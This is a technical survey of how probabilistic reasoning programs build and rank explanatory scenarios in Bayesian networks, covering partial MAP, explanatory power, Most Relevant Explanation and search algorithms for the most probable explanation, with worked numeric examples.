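Shimony wanted to drop more than the graph allows. In *Algorithms for Irrelevance-Based Partial MAPs* (1991) he lets a story leave out possible causes if they make no difference to the events it mentions. For every variable v in the story, and every way u of filling in the ancestors of v that the story leaves out, the test requires

P(v | parents in the story, u) = P(v | parents in the story)

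An omitted variable only has to be irrelevant given the values that the story assigns. Suppose an effect has four possible causes and occurs with probability 0.9 if at least one is present and 0.1 if none is. The graph connects all four to the effect, so none of them is irrelevant in general. But once a story sets the first cause to present, the other three make no difference to the effect's probability and can be left out. Five partial stories, one for each cause being present and one in which all are absent, replace sixteen complete ones.

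Exact equality is fragile. Harry sneezes with probability 0.9 if he has only an allergy attack and 0.99 if he also has a cold, so by the strict test a story with an allergy must still say whether he has a cold. Probabilities estimated from data are almost never exactly equal, even when the real ones are. Shimony therefore added a tolerance, δ, between 0 and 1. A variable v passes the tolerant test, called *δ-independence*, if

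min P(v | parents in the story, u) ≥ (1 − δ) × max P(v | parents in the story, u)

where the minimum and maximum run over all the ways of filling in the missing ancestors. For Harry's sneezing, 0.9 / 0.99 is about 0.91, so a tolerance of 0.1 is enough.

With that tolerance, the story "cat causing allergy" no longer needs to mention a cold. This suits Shimony's purpose of explaining the sneezing, but it doesn't work for explaining the probability of a cold, because the story belongs neither with those for a cold nor with those against it. The stories can also overlap. "Cold" and "cat causing allergy" each have a posterior of 0.52, and these sum to more than one because both stories include the case in which Harry has a cold and an allergy.

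Both problems disappear if every story has to state the target. A story with a cold can then omit the cat and the allergy, but a story without one must keep them, since nothing else could have made Harry sneeze. That leaves "cold" at 0.52 and "no cold, cat causing allergy" at 0.48. These two stories cover every case once, so they give the exact posterior, provided the program sums out the cat and the allergy instead of taking a single entry from the table. However, the reader no longer sees that a cold usually comes with the absence of a cat, which QIQ lists as a reason for that story's probability.

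The choice of δ is a weak point. At δ = 1 the test allows every omission, and Shimony concedes that the right value is not obvious. It may have to differ from node to node, perhaps according to the sampling error in the data. Lacave and Díez describe the tolerance as a limit on the difference between two probabilities, but Shimony's test uses their ratio, and the two can give different results. If a cause raises the probability of a rare effect from 0.001 to 0.01, a difference limit of 0.05 would treat it as irrelevant, while Shimony's test would do so only if δ were at least 0.9. Lacave and Díez also list a third criterion, *quasi-independence*, by which a parent is relevant only if it contributes more to the probability of the event it explains than its own prior probability.

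Chajewska and Halpern doubt that any of this makes explanations short. Under Shimony's test, each observed event brings in at least one whole chain of causes back to a node with no parents. They also expect exact independence to remove many variables only in limited contexts.

### Merging values that make no difference

Dropping variables also fails when the story needs a variable but not its exact value. In *Relevant Explanations* (1993), Shimony gives the example of Jack, who turns up at the train tracks. Either he meant to go there or someone kidnapped him, and kidnapping is 50 times less probable. If he meant to go, he could have used any of 99 equally likely methods, such as walking or taking a bus. Each of those stories gets 1/99 of the probability that he meant to go, so kidnapping, at 1/50, is about twice as probable as any of them. The story still needs the method variable, because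 one of its possible values is "none", and Jack would not be at the tracks without a method or a kidnapper.

Shimony lets a story assign a variable a set of values, such as "by some method or other". The set must correspond to an existing concept, and the events that depend on the variable must be equally probable whichever value in the set is true. All 99 methods get Jack to the tracks, so they merge, and the intentional trip becomes the most probable story. Hepatitis A and B can also merge if they make the symptom equally probable. Without these conditions, a program could merge all the values of every variable, and its explanation would again be empty.

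Merging values does not change the target's posterior if the values either all satisfy the target or all contradict it, because the program only adds up probabilities it would have added anyway. If the target is hepatitis A, merging it with hepatitis B makes the explanation useless. Chajewska and Halpern object to the second condition for a different reason. It would prevent two coins biased towards heads by different amounts from being merged into "a coin biased towards heads", although that is the natural explanation for a run of heads. Loosening the condition to allow similar probabilities would let the coins merge, but Chajewska and Halpern think that merged values should also work through the same causal mechanism. This is sensible because two quite different causes can happen to have the same strength, but the probability tables alone do not contain enough information to check whether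 the mechanism is the same.

### Leaving out what is normal

Mentioning only what is unusual can also shorten a story. Lacave and Díez describe this criterion, which comes from the work of Gámez and his colleagues. The fullest treatment in that work is *Simplifying explanations in Bayesian belief networks* (De Campos, Gámez and Moral, 2001). For example, the variable "meningitis" usually has the value "absent", so a medical explanation need not mention meningitis unless the patient has it.

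Leaving normal values out of a story does not change the posterior as long as the program keeps them in its calculation. But the reader has to know whether an unmentioned variable has its normal value or the program has summed it out. The story "cold" has a probability of 0.47 if it omits "no cat" because that is normal, and 0.52 if the program has summed out the cat.

Whether a value is normal also depends on the rest of the story. Harry usually has no allergy attack, so a program that used only each variable's prior probability would always omit "no allergy". But when he is near a cat, the probability of no attack is only 0.2, which makes it the most surprising part of the story. Similarly, a doctor with a feverish patient may want to read that the patient does not have meningitis. Some variables, such as a patient's sex, have no normal value. Lacave and Díez report that criteria based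 on independence and relevance work better when it is hard to decide which value is normal.

### Merging linked variables

Henrion and Druzdzel suggest combining linked variables, for example by absorbing the allergy into the cat, so that the cat causes sneezing directly. The new link needs a strength of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the chance that the cat sets off an allergy attack and that the attack makes Harry sneeze. The four stories then become three:

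| Scenario | Product | Joint probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cold, no cat | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.9 | 0.0648 |
| Cold, cat | 0.08 × 0.1 × 0.972 | 0.0078 |
| No cold, cat | 0.92 × 0.1 × 0.72 | 0.0662 |

The figure 0.972 is the noisy-OR of 0.9 and 0.72. The posterior probability of a cold is still 0.52, because the merger sums out the allergy exactly. Redrawing the arrow but keeping the old strength of 0.9 would give 0.47, wrongly making a cold seem less likely than not.

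The shorter network is safe only while the allergy has no other observed effect. If Harry's eyes also itch, the allergy links the itching to the sneezing, and a network in which the cat causes each symptom separately would not reproduce that link. The merged story also leaves out the possibility that a cat is present but has not set off an attack, which matters to anyone deciding whether to treat the allergy or remove the cat.

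### When a distinction is worth keeping

Pearl concluded that probabilities alone cannot settle how finely to divide a hypothesis. Splitting good health into ten trips makes sense if a travel agent wants payment for a particular ticket, but not if the person only wants to know whether they are ill. Similarly, suppose one disease has ten equally likely prognoses and a rival disease has only one. If the ten require nearly the same treatment, Pearl says a doctor should compare the two diseases first and then choose among the prognoses. If each requires drastically different action and any error could be devastating, the doctor should compare the prognoses separately from the start.

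Someone has to know what the explanation is for before the program ranks anything. Pearl writes that the most probable explanation makes sense only within a small world prepared by "a fairly astute decision maker". In scenario-based explanation, the user provides part of this purpose by naming the target, which fixes one distinction that every story must keep. But if the target is some other disease, naming it doesn't tell the program whether to separate hepatitis A from hepatitis B. That depends on whether the doctor would act differently for one than for the other.

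## Choosing the measure by which scenarios are ranked

After choosing the variables, the designer must choose a measure for ranking the stories. Henrion and Druzdzel, like Pearl, used posterior probability, so their best story is the one most likely to be true given the evidence. In *Knowledge in Flux* (1988), the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors proposed instead that a good explanation is one that would have made the evidence less surprising. The two standards often lead to the same choice, but Chajewska and Halpern constructed a case in which they lead to opposite ones.

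### A coin that lands tails

A bag holds 100 coins. Ninety-nine of them land heads nine times out of ten, and the other lands tails nine times out of ten. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it and gets tails.

| Coin | Prior | Chance of tails | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased to heads | 0.99 | 0.1 | 0.099 | 0.92 |
| Biased to tails | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.08 |

The heads-biased coin has the higher posterior probability, by eleven to one, but it is a strange answer to the question of why the coin landed tails. Such a coin seldom lands tails, and the toss has made it less probable than before. Chajewska and Halpern accept that it may be the correct diagnosis, but they would not call it an explanation. The tails-biased coin would account for the toss very well, but there is only an 8 percent chance that it is the coin that was tossed.

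### Explanatory power

Gärdenfors begins with the person who asks for an explanation. That person already knows that some event e has happened but did not expect it. To judge a proposed explanation x, one therefore goes back to what the person would believe without knowing e, keeping their other beliefs as far as possible. In a belief network this is easy, because the program can remove e from the evidence and leave the other observations in place. Then x explains e if the person does not already know x and

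P(e | x) > P(e)

What counts as an explanation therefore depends on what the listener already knows. Gärdenfors gives the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years in asbestos manufacturing. A close friend who knows about the job needs to hear that 70 percent of people who work with asbestos develop the disease, while someone who knows the dangers of asbestos but doesn't know Mr Johansson needs to hear about the job.

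*Explanatory power* is the amount by which x raises the probability of e. Gärdenfors measured it as a difference, but Chajewska and Halpern use a ratio:

explanatory power = P(e | x) / P(e)

Their reason is that raising a probability from 0.500001 to 0.51 relieves little surprise, while raising it from 0.000001 to 0.01 relieves a great deal, although the increase is the same. Halpern and Pearl (2005) point out in *Causes and Explanations* that the choice doesn't affect the ranking of rival explanations of the same event, because P(e) is the same for all of them.

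In the coin case, P(e) is 0.108, so the heads-biased coin has an explanatory power of 0.93 and the tails-biased coin one of 8.3. Bayes' rule connects these figures to the posteriors:

posterior probability = explanatory power × prior probability

Ranking by posterior probability therefore takes explanatory power into account. The tails-biased coin has nine times the explanatory power, but its prior is 99 times smaller.

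Ranking by explanatory power alone ignores the prior. If a common disease and a rare one make a symptom equally probable, they rank as equally good explanations. Adding an irrelevant detail doesn't lower an explanation's power, so "cold and no dog" explains Harry's sneezing exactly as well as "cold". Adding a relevant detail can even raise it. "Cold and allergy attack" has the highest explanatory power in Harry's network, because having both makes him sneeze with probability 0.99, but its posterior probability is only 0.046. Halpern and Pearl note that explanations with more power are typically more detailed and hence less likely.

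Chajewska and Halpern found two further problems with the definition. It allows an explanation to include the event being explained, so "Harry sneezed and a coin landed heads" can explain Harry's sneezing because it gives the sneezing a probability of 1. It also allows a symptom to explain a disease, since learning of the symptom makes the disease more probable. They fix both problems by requiring that whatever explains an event come before it in the causal order.

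### Keeping power and prior apart

Chajewska and Halpern rank the remaining explanations by two numbers, explanatory power and prior probability. One explanation is better than another only if it is at least as good on both and better on at least one. "Cold" now ranks above "cold and no dog", which has the same power but a lower prior, and the common disease ranks above the rare one.

The coins remain unranked because each scores higher on one measure. Chajewska and Halpern would let the user decide which measure matters more. Such a wide gap, they add, may mean that something is wrong with the model, for example that the bag holds more tails-biased coins than the user thought. Their other example is a sheltered patch of lawn that is wet in the morning. Rain does not always reach it, so "rain and wind" has more power than "rain" but a lower prior, and they think a useful system should show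 both. A ranking by posterior probability would always put "rain" first, because it is the less detailed story.

Because the order is so cautious, it leaves some explanations in Harry's network unranked. "Cold" has a power of 6.5 and a prior of 0.08, while "cat" has a power of 5.3 and a prior of 0.1, so the order does not rank them. Nor does it rank "cold" against "cold and allergy attack". The order can also keep explanations that almost anyone would reject. Suppose two of four coins favour heads, and a coin drawn from the four lands heads three times in a row. The natural explanation is that it was one of the two heads-biased coins. "One of those two, or this particular tails-biased coin" has less power but a higher prior, so the order does not reject it. Chajewska and Halpern concede that their order is too weak. A program that has room for only three or four stories on a screen needs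 some way to choose among the explanations the order leaves unranked.

### Most Relevant Explanation

*Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* combines the two numbers into one score, the *generalised Bayes factor*:

GBF(x; e) = P(e | x) / P(e | not x)

Here "not x" covers every alternative to x. The score also equals the odds of x after the evidence divided by the odds of x before it. A score of 1 means that the evidence did not change the probability of x. On a scale that the statistician Harold Jeffreys devised for Bayes factors, a score between 10 and 30 is strong support. The method, called Most Relevant Explanation, searches all assignments to some or all of the target variables (the variables that an explanation may mention) and returns the one with the highest score.

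For "cold", the chance of sneezing is 0.9072 with a cold and 0.072 without one, which gives 12.6. These are the scores for several explanations of Harry's sneezing:

| Explanation | Prior | Posterior | Explanatory power | GBF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | 0.080 | 0.52 | 6.54 | 12.6 |
| Allergy attack | 0.080 | 0.52 | 6.54 | 12.6 |
| Cold, no dog | 0.072 | 0.47 | 6.54 | 11.5 |
| Cold, no cat | 0.072 | 0.47 | 6.48 | 11.3 |
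| Cat | 0.100 | 0.53 | 5.33 | 10.3 |
| Cold, allergy attack | 0.006 | 0.05 | 7.13 | 7.4 |
| No dog | 0.900 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.0 |

"No dog" has by far the highest posterior probability but explains nothing, so it scores 1. "Cold and allergy attack" has the most explanatory power but a low score. The method returns "cold" and "allergy attack" as equally good explanations, and adding details to either lowers the score.

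To see why needless detail costs something, write r for the explanatory power. The score is then

GBF = 1 + (r − 1) / (1 − r × prior)

An irrelevant detail reduces the prior without changing r, so the score falls whenever r is above 1. It falls further when the detail is improbable. "Cold and no dog" scores 11.5, while "cold and dog" scores 6.8.

A relevant detail raises a scenario's score only if it makes a large enough difference. Once Harry accepts that he has a cold, an allergy attack raises the chance of sneezing only from 0.9 to 0.99, a factor of 1.1. To raise the score of "cold", a detail would need a factor above 1.93, which is the prior probability of having no cold divided by its posterior probability (0.92 / 0.477). The allergy attack has a factor of 12.6 on its own, and the drop to 1.1 is another form of explaining away.

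The main example in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks* is an electrical circuit with four gates, A to D, that should block the current, but current is flowing. It can get through if A is defective, or if B is defective together with C or D. The most probable statement about any single gate is that D works (0.70), which does not explain the current. The assignment that makes the current most probable has all four gates defective. The most probable complete assignment has B and C defective and the other two working, but it does not show that the working gates are irrelevant. Most Relevant Explanation gives the three faults that an engineer would list: B and C (42.6), A (39.4), and B and D (35.9).

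Ranking by raw score alone would give a different list, because the four highest scores all belong to versions of the first fault, such as "B and C defective, A working" at 42.2. The method therefore drops any explanation if a shorter version scores at least as well or a longer version scores better.

The small gap between 42.6 and 42.2 points to a weakness in the score, which never falls below a story's explanatory power, however many irrelevant details the story contains. "Cold" with a hundred irrelevant coin tosses attached would still score above 6.5, although its posterior probability would be practically zero. The shorter of two versions of the same story reliably scores higher, but the score penalizes a story only slightly for being improbable from the start.

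For a single yes-or-no question, the score does not depend on the prior. The tails-biased coin scores 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and the heads-biased coin 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.11. If the bag held 9,999 heads-biased coins instead of 99, the scores would be the same, but the posterior probability of the tails-biased coin would fall to less than one in a thousand. The score resolves the tie that Chajewska and Halpern left to the user, but only by favoring explanatory power.

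Users sometimes want the most relevant cause rather than the most probable one. *A Taxonomy of Explainable Bayesian Networks* (2021) gives the example of smoking, which is a probable cause of shortness of breath but not the most relevant one. In a well-known teaching network for chest disease, 50 percent of all patients smoke, compared with 63 percent of those who are short of breath. Smoking scores only 1.7 because it was already common, while bronchitis scores 6.1.

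### Tests on faults and on people

Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2012), in *Most Relevant Explanation*, tested the method on five diagnostic networks. They drew cases at random from each network, kept those with at least one abnormal observation, and used the abnormal observations to look for the faulty variables. They compared the methods on precision, the share of reported faults that were real, and recall, the share of real faults that were reported. Most Relevant Explanation did better than the most probable assignment on one or both measures in four of the networks. Its explanations were also short, averaging 4.3 variables in a network with twelve target variables. It did worse on the fifth network, Munin, where every target variable was faulty in every test case, so a short explanation was bound to miss some.

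This success is partly due to how Yuan and colleagues scored the answers. When cases come from the network itself, the most probable complete assignment is the one most likely to be right about every variable at once. It is often right because it marks rare faults as absent, but precision and recall don't count correctly identified absences. When each method could offer three answers, Yuan and colleagues also counted only the most precise one, which helps a method whose answers differ from each other.

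The search also takes a lot of computation. Twelve yes-or-no variables have 4,096 complete assignments but 531,440 partial ones, and Yuan and colleagues had to try them all. In *An Exact Algorithm for Solving Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, Zhu and Yuan (2015) later found a way to rule out many candidates without scoring them.

In *Evaluating computational models of explanation using human judgments*, Pacer, Williams and colleagues (2013) tested whether people share this idea of a good explanation. They taught participants a causal system through a story about alien diseases or lake ecology. In one version, which copied the circuit, a fever required two proteins, one disease produced both, and other diseases produced one each. In the first experiment, 109 participants gave what they thought was the best explanation of an observed event, and in the second, participants rated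 explanations that the researchers supplied. In both, Most Relevant Explanation and causal explanation trees, a method described below, matched people's judgements better than the most probable explanation did.

The winners had some advantage, since Pacer and colleagues took one network from a paper that argued for Most Relevant Explanation and the other from a paper that argued for causal explanation trees. The results still suggest that high posterior probability is not enough to make something sound like an explanation. However, the participants were asked to explain an event, not why a program had arrived at a particular probability.

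### Explanation trees and most frugal explanations

In an *explanation tree*, each node is a variable, each branch is one of its values, and each path from the root to a leaf is an explanation. In the version Flores and colleagues proposed in 2005, the program grows the tree by adding the variable that is most informative about the other explanatory variables. It stops extending a branch when the branch becomes too improbable or another variable would add too little information, and it ranks the finished paths by posterior probability.

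Nielsen, Pellet and Elisseeff (2012), in *Explanation Trees for Causal Bayesian Networks*, object that a variable can be informative about the other variables and still be irrelevant to the event. Their program builds a *causal explanation tree* by adding the variable with the most causal influence on the event. It scores each path by how much the event's probability would change if someone forced the variables to take the values on that path.

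Their best example is a drug that does harm. It lowers the recovery rate from 70 to 60 percent in men and from 30 to 20 percent in women. The most probable explanation of a recovery is "male and took the drug", and the ordinary tree gives the same answer, because men who took the drug make up half of all those who recovered. The causal tree ranks "male and did not take the drug" higher. Most Relevant Explanation also puts "male" first, but it gives "took the drug" a score of 1.25, which wrongly suggests that the drug helped. People who took the drug recovered more often than the rest only because more of them were men. The generalised Bayes factor measures association, so a program that uses it to explain events also needs a causal check.

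Trees have their own weakness in that they grow one variable at a time. In the circuit, neither kind of tree found the two-gate faults, because B alone is not informative enough to come first.

A *most frugal explanation* is an assignment that a program picks by summing over only the background variables it considers relevant and giving the others randomly sampled values. Kwisthout (2014), in *Most Frugal Explanations in Bayesian Networks*, proposes it as a way to approximate the most probable explanation with less computation, so scenarios are still ranked by posterior probability. For example, when Mr Jones is late for work, his colleagues consider whether his train was delayed but ignore which side of 11th Street he walked on, although that would matter if he had walked into a bank robbery there. In a patient-monitoring network, loss of blood volume has a probability of 0.58 as the explanation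 of two alarming readings, and the next most probable explanation has 0.11. With a gap that large, a random value for a minor variable is unlikely to change which explanation ranks first. Someone still has to decide which variables are minor, and Kwisthout, in *Speeding up approximate MAP by applying domain knowledge about relevant variables*, studies whether knowledge of the subject can help them decide.

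### Matching the measure to the question

Posterior probability is the right measure for explaining a computed probability because the posteriors of the separate stories that include the conclusion add up to it. For example, the posteriors of the three stories with a cold add up to 0.52. Bayes factors do not add up in this way, and a reader who learned only that a cold has a Bayes factor of 12.6 could easily take a cold for a near certainty.

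In the cab problem, the witness's report gives Blue a Bayes factor of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, whatever the proportion of Blue cabs in the city. Someone who treats that factor as the odds will arrive at the typical wrong answer of 0.80. Ranking stories by Bayes factor would therefore encourage people to neglect prior probabilities, the error that scenario-based explanation is supposed to correct.

Explanatory power, or a score based on it, suits the other question, why something happened. A list of working gates doesn't help a mechanic who wants to know what would make current flow through a dead circuit. The answer should still include the posterior probability, because the explanation that best accounts for an event may well be false. For example, the tails-biased coin best explains the toss, but the odds against it are eleven to one.

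Chajewska and Halpern draw a related distinction between explaining a fact and explaining a belief. Wet grass can explain why someone believes it rained, but not why it rained. The probability that the program assigns to Harry's cold is a belief in this sense. The barking did not give Harry a cold, so a causal account of his sneezing would leave it out. But the barking raised the probability of a cold from 0.27 to 0.45, so an explanation of the new probability has to include it.

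## Finding the most probable scenarios

To find the stories with the highest posterior probability, a program can rank them by their joint probability with the evidence. It does not need to sum these joint probabilities to get the probability of the evidence, because dividing each one by that same number would not change their order.

### The scenario tree

The simplest procedure, described by Poole (1993) in *The use of conflicts in searching Bayesian networks*, orders the variables so that parents come before their children, then builds a tree by branching on the value of each variable in turn. Each path from the root to a leaf is a complete story, and multiplying the table entries along the path gives its joint probability. The program abandons a branch as soon as it contradicts the evidence.

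When Harry has sneezed, seen the paw marks and heard the barking, four variables remain unobserved. They give 16 paths, of which only four have a probability above zero. Henrion (1991), in *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets*, worked with a much larger network, QMR-BN, which covers 576 diseases and over 4,000 findings in internal medicine. The diseases alone can combine in 2⁵⁷⁶ ways, a number with 174 digits, so no computer could list them all.

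### The best story in one pass

Pearl (1986), in *Distributed Revision of Belief Commitment in Multi-Hypotheses Interpretation*, found the most probable explanation without listing the alternatives. His method takes the ordinary calculation of a posterior and replaces its sums with maximisations. This works because a program can maximise part of a product separately when a variable appears only in that part:

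max over x, y of f(x) g(x, y) = max over x of [ f(x) × max over y of g(x, y) ]

Each variable then needs only a short message from each neighbour, containing one number for each value of the variable at the parent's end of the arrow. Pearl writes π* for messages from parents and λ* for messages from children. If X has parents U and V and children Y and Z, the program calculates

score(x) = λ*_Y(x) × λ*_Z(x) × max over u, v of P(x | u, v) π*(u) π*(v)

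The score is proportional to the probability of the most probable complete story in which X has the value x. An observed variable contributes 1 for its observed value and 0 for any other, and a variable without parents contributes its prior.

Harry's network is a single chain if one ignores the direction of the arrows: barking, dog, paw marks, cat, allergy, sneezing, cold. One pass along it, starting from the barking, gives these figures:

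| Variable reached | Best score if true | Best score if false |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Cat | 0.1 × 0.775 × 0.05 = 0.003875 | 0.9 × 0.55 × 0.05 = 0.02475 |
| Allergy | 0.8 × 0.003875 = 0.0031 (cat) | 1 × 0.02475 = 0.02475 (no cat) |
| Cold | 0.08 × 0.9 × 0.02475 = 0.00178 (no allergy) | 0.92 × 0.9 × 0.0031 = 0.00257 (allergy) |

The brackets show which value of the previous variable gave the higher score. For example, "no allergy" could also have come from a cat that set off no attack, but that combination scores only 0.2 × 0.003875 = 0.000775, so the program drops it. "No cold" has the higher score at the end of the chain, and following the brackets back from it gives the whole story, in which a cat caused an allergy attack and a dog was also present. In the best story with a cold, there is no cat and no allergy, and the dog left the paw marks.

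If the program adds the probabilities of the routes instead of keeping only the highest, the last row becomes 0.00208 and 0.00257, and the probability of a cold is 0.45, as before.

Pearl noticed that an unobserved effect can link its causes when a program maximises, though it has no influence on belief in them when the program sums. In Pearl's example, nobody explaining a car accident brings up lung cancer merely because both can lead to death. A program can avoid this problem by first deleting barren variables, which are unobserved and have no observed descendants.

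### Beyond the top two

If the program sends messages in both directions, it learns the best story for each value of each variable. The second-best story overall must differ from the best one somewhere, so it is bound to be among them. The third-best need not be, as Harry's four possible stories show:

| Story (the dog is present in all of them) | Posterior |
|---|---|
| No cold, cat, allergy | 0.552 |
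| Cold, no cat, no allergy | 0.383 |
| Cold, cat, allergy | 0.053 |
| Cold, cat, no allergy | 0.012 |

Every value of cold, cat and allergy occurs in one of the top two stories. The other two stories are never the most probable for any value, so Pearl's method cannot find them. Lacave and Díez conclude that the method is adequate only when the top two explanations are much more probable than the rest. That is true for Harry, where the top two together have 94 percent of the probability.

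One way to find the next most probable story is to divide up the stories that remain. After finding "no cold, cat, allergy", the program splits the rest into three groups: stories with a cold, stories with neither cold nor cat, and stories with a cat but neither cold nor allergy. It runs the maximising pass in each group. Only the group with a cold contains a possible story, and its most probable one is the second in the table. The program then splits the rest of that group in the same way, which yields the third story, and so on. Because the groups never overlap and together cover all the remaining stories, the most probable story found in any group must be the next on the list.

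*Efficient enumeration of instantiations in Bayesian networks* (Srinivas and Nayak, 1996) describes a program that instead passes ordered lists between variables. To combine two lists, the program first pairs their top items. The next-best pair must contain the top item of one list and the second item of the other, so the program compares only a few candidates. It computes further items only when it needs them. In a randomly generated, loop-free network of 500 variables, preparation took two minutes on a workstation of the time. Each of the 600 most probable stories then took an average of 11 milliseconds, and later ones did not appear to take longer. For networks of any shape, *An efficient approach for finding the MPE in belief networks* (Li and D'Ambrosio, 1993) gives a method that, after finding the most probable story, finds the next in linear time.

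### Searching each side separately

A single ranked list of stories can leave out one side of the argument. Suppose a disease has a posterior probability of 0.3, spread over thirty stories of 0.01 each, while five stories without the disease have a probability of 0.1 each. The top five stories would then all be ones without the disease, and the reader would not see how the patient could have it.

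To fix this, the program runs the search twice with the target entered as evidence, first as true and then as false. For Harry, the first run returns the three stories with a cold, and the second returns the one without. The program must compare the results by their joint probabilities, because if it rescaled the probabilities in each run to add up to 1, the only story without a cold would get a probability of 1.

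A single pass is enough to find one story per side, provided it ends at the target, as the pass above did. *Systematic vs. Non-systematic Algorithms for Solving the MPE Task* addresses the more general problem of finding the best complete assignment for each value of each variable, which Marinescu, Kask and Dechter (2003) call *singleton optimality*.

### How hard the problem is

Harry's network is easy because it is *singly connected*, meaning that only one path joins any two variables. In such networks Pearl's method takes time proportional to the number of variables, as long as the probability tables stay small. Park and Darwiche (2004), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, set out how the difficulty grows. Their results concern yes-or-no versions of each task, such as whether any story has a probability above a given number:

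| Task | Singly connected network | Any network |
|---|---|---|
| Find the most probable complete explanation | Linear time | NP-complete |
| Compute a probability | Linear time | PP-complete |
| Find the most probable partial explanation | NP-complete | NP^PP-complete |

In an NP-complete problem, each proposed answer is easy to check, but there may be exponentially many of them. For example, a program can quickly calculate the probability of a complete story by multiplication, but no known method always finds the most probable story quickly. A PP-complete problem requires considering all the possibilities together. Finding the best partial explanation involves both difficulties, because the program must search many candidates and calculate a sum to check each one. Even in singly connected networks, no fast method can guarantee finding a partial explanation whose probability is within a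 fixed factor of the best, unless every NP problem has a fast solution.

The extra difficulty arises because the program must finish all its sums before it maximises, even when another order would keep the tables much smaller. After Harry's sneeze, for example, summing out the cat and then picking the better value of cold gives 0.52, the posterior probability of a cold. Picking the better value of cold separately for each value of cat and then adding gives 0.467 + 0.477 = 0.944, which is not the probability of any story.

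Park and Darwiche estimated how much computation was needed on 100 random networks of 100 variables. Their measure was *width*, which is roughly the number of variables in the largest intermediate table. Each extra yes-or-no variable doubles the size of that table. The widths ranged from 11 to 18 when the variables could be processed in any order, but from 22 to 34 when the explanation had to include 25 particular variables. The problem is hardest when the explanation includes an intermediate number of variables, because an explanation with very few variables needs few comparisons and one with nearly all of them needs few sums.

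A program cannot safely avoid this computation by finding the most probable complete story and deleting the unwanted variables, because overspecification can make that story include the less probable value of the target.

### Why many real networks are manageable

These results describe the worst cases. If a network has only a few loops, a program can break them by fixing the values of some variables. It then solves the rest of the network once for each combination of those values and compares the best story from each. Pearl's example has four diseases and four symptoms, with two of the symptoms present and two absent. Fixing the first disease removes the loops. If it is present, the best story has no other disease, and if it is absent, the second and third diseases must both be present. The program compares only these two candidates, with joint probabilities of 0.0008 and 0.0072, instead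 of all sixteen. The computation doubles with each yes-or-no variable it has to fix.

In the same example, the most probable story can change suddenly. The first disease has a prior of 0.01. If that prior rose past 0.0804, the most probable story would switch from two diseases to a single, different disease, although the posterior of each disease would change only gradually.

The rarity of most diseases and faults also helps the search, because stories that contain many of them have almost no probability. Henrion's program, TopN, starts with no diseases and adds one at a time. If adding a disease to a story doesn't make the story more probable, the program never tries that disease in any longer version of the story. This is safe when causes explain one another away, as noisy-OR causes do, but not when an effect requires several causes together, as a fire does. Henrion describes a successor,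 TopEpsilon, in *Efficient Search-Based Inference for Noisy-OR Belief Networks* (1996). It handles noisy-OR networks with more than two levels and lists every complete story whose joint probability is at least a chosen ε.

Poole's program relies on lopsided probabilities too. It explores the most promising branch first and uses *conflicts*, sets of parts that cannot all be working given the observations. He tested it on simulated adding circuits in which each gate worked with probability 0.99999 and one output was wrong. The program found the five most probable faults in a network of 39,000 nodes in 275 seconds. For an error in the last bit of a smaller circuit, using conflicts reduced the time from 718 seconds to 4. But Poole tried only this kind of circuit, and he warned that the method becomes very inefficient when probabilities are less extreme.

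Finding the most probable scenario can be easy even in a large network if there are few observations. *Integrating probabilistic, taxonomic and causal knowledge in abductive diagnosis* (Lin and Goebel, 1991) treats a scenario as a tree of causes that connects the observations. It gives each causal link a weight of log(1/p), so the most probable scenario is the tree with the lowest total weight. With k observations, n nodes and e links, the time grows as 3ᵏn + 2ᵏe, which is exponential only in the number of observations. But these scenarios mention only events that happen, so, like some of Shimony's partial stories, they can belong to neither side of the comparison.

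### Current solvers

Leading exact solvers, such as AND/OR branch-and-bound and toulbar2, keep track of the most probable complete story found so far. They calculate an upper limit on the probability of any story in each unexplored branch, and discard the branch if that limit is below the best story's probability. *Mini-buckets*, a standard way to calculate the limit, splits a large calculation into smaller ones and maximises each separately. These may use different values for the same variable, so the result can be too high but never too low. Tighter limits let the solver discard more branches but take longer to calculate.

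In *Learning to Bound*, Vyas, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to predict these limits in milliseconds. They tested it on 30 benchmark models. On the Bayesian networks among them, its limits were five to ten times tighter than those of mini-buckets. On the most densely connected models, ten-minute searches found solutions that scored 1 to 6 percent better on average.

Predicted limits don't guarantee that the search will find the best story, because a single limit that is too low can cause the search to discard it. Vyas and colleagues therefore add a safety margin. Without it, only 47 percent of the limits for one Bayesian network were high enough. On one large grid, a margin meant to make 95 percent of the limits high enough did so for only 17 percent, although a stricter setting raised this to 100 percent. Even then, the guarantee applies to each limit separately, not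 to a whole search.

*Learning to Condition* (Malhotra, Arya and colleagues, 2025) also uses learning to shorten the search. It trains a neural network to choose variables and fix their values, which leaves the solver a smaller problem, but a wrong choice would exclude the best story. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) describes circuits built from sums and products in which at most one input to each sum is above zero for any complete assignment. With a further condition on the products, one pass through the circuit finds the best story, but converting an ordinary belief network into such a circuit can make it enormous. All this work concerns the single best assignment, so a program that needs several stories for each side must still divide up the remaining assignments or use a similar method.

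### What an approximate search can miss

When exact search takes too long, a program can start from any complete story and change one variable at a time, as long as each change makes the story more probable. *Learning to Guide Local Search for MPE Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models* (2026) identifies poor local optima, stories that no single change improves, as a central problem. In Harry's network, "cold, no cat, no allergy" is one. Removing the cold leaves the sneezing without a cause, adding an allergy without a cat is impossible, and adding a cat lowers the posterior from 0.383 to 0.012. The search therefore stops at this story and never finds the better one, which differs in all three variables. Random moves or a record of the stories already visited can help the search escape, and Park and Darwiche found that local search with such methods often gave accurate partial explanations.

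If the program misses a story, the probabilities of the stories it found will add up to too little. If it can calculate the exact posterior, it can check each side separately. For example, if it missed "cold, no cat, no allergy", the stories it found with a cold would add up to only 0.065. The exact posterior of a cold is 0.448, so 0.383 would be missing from that side.

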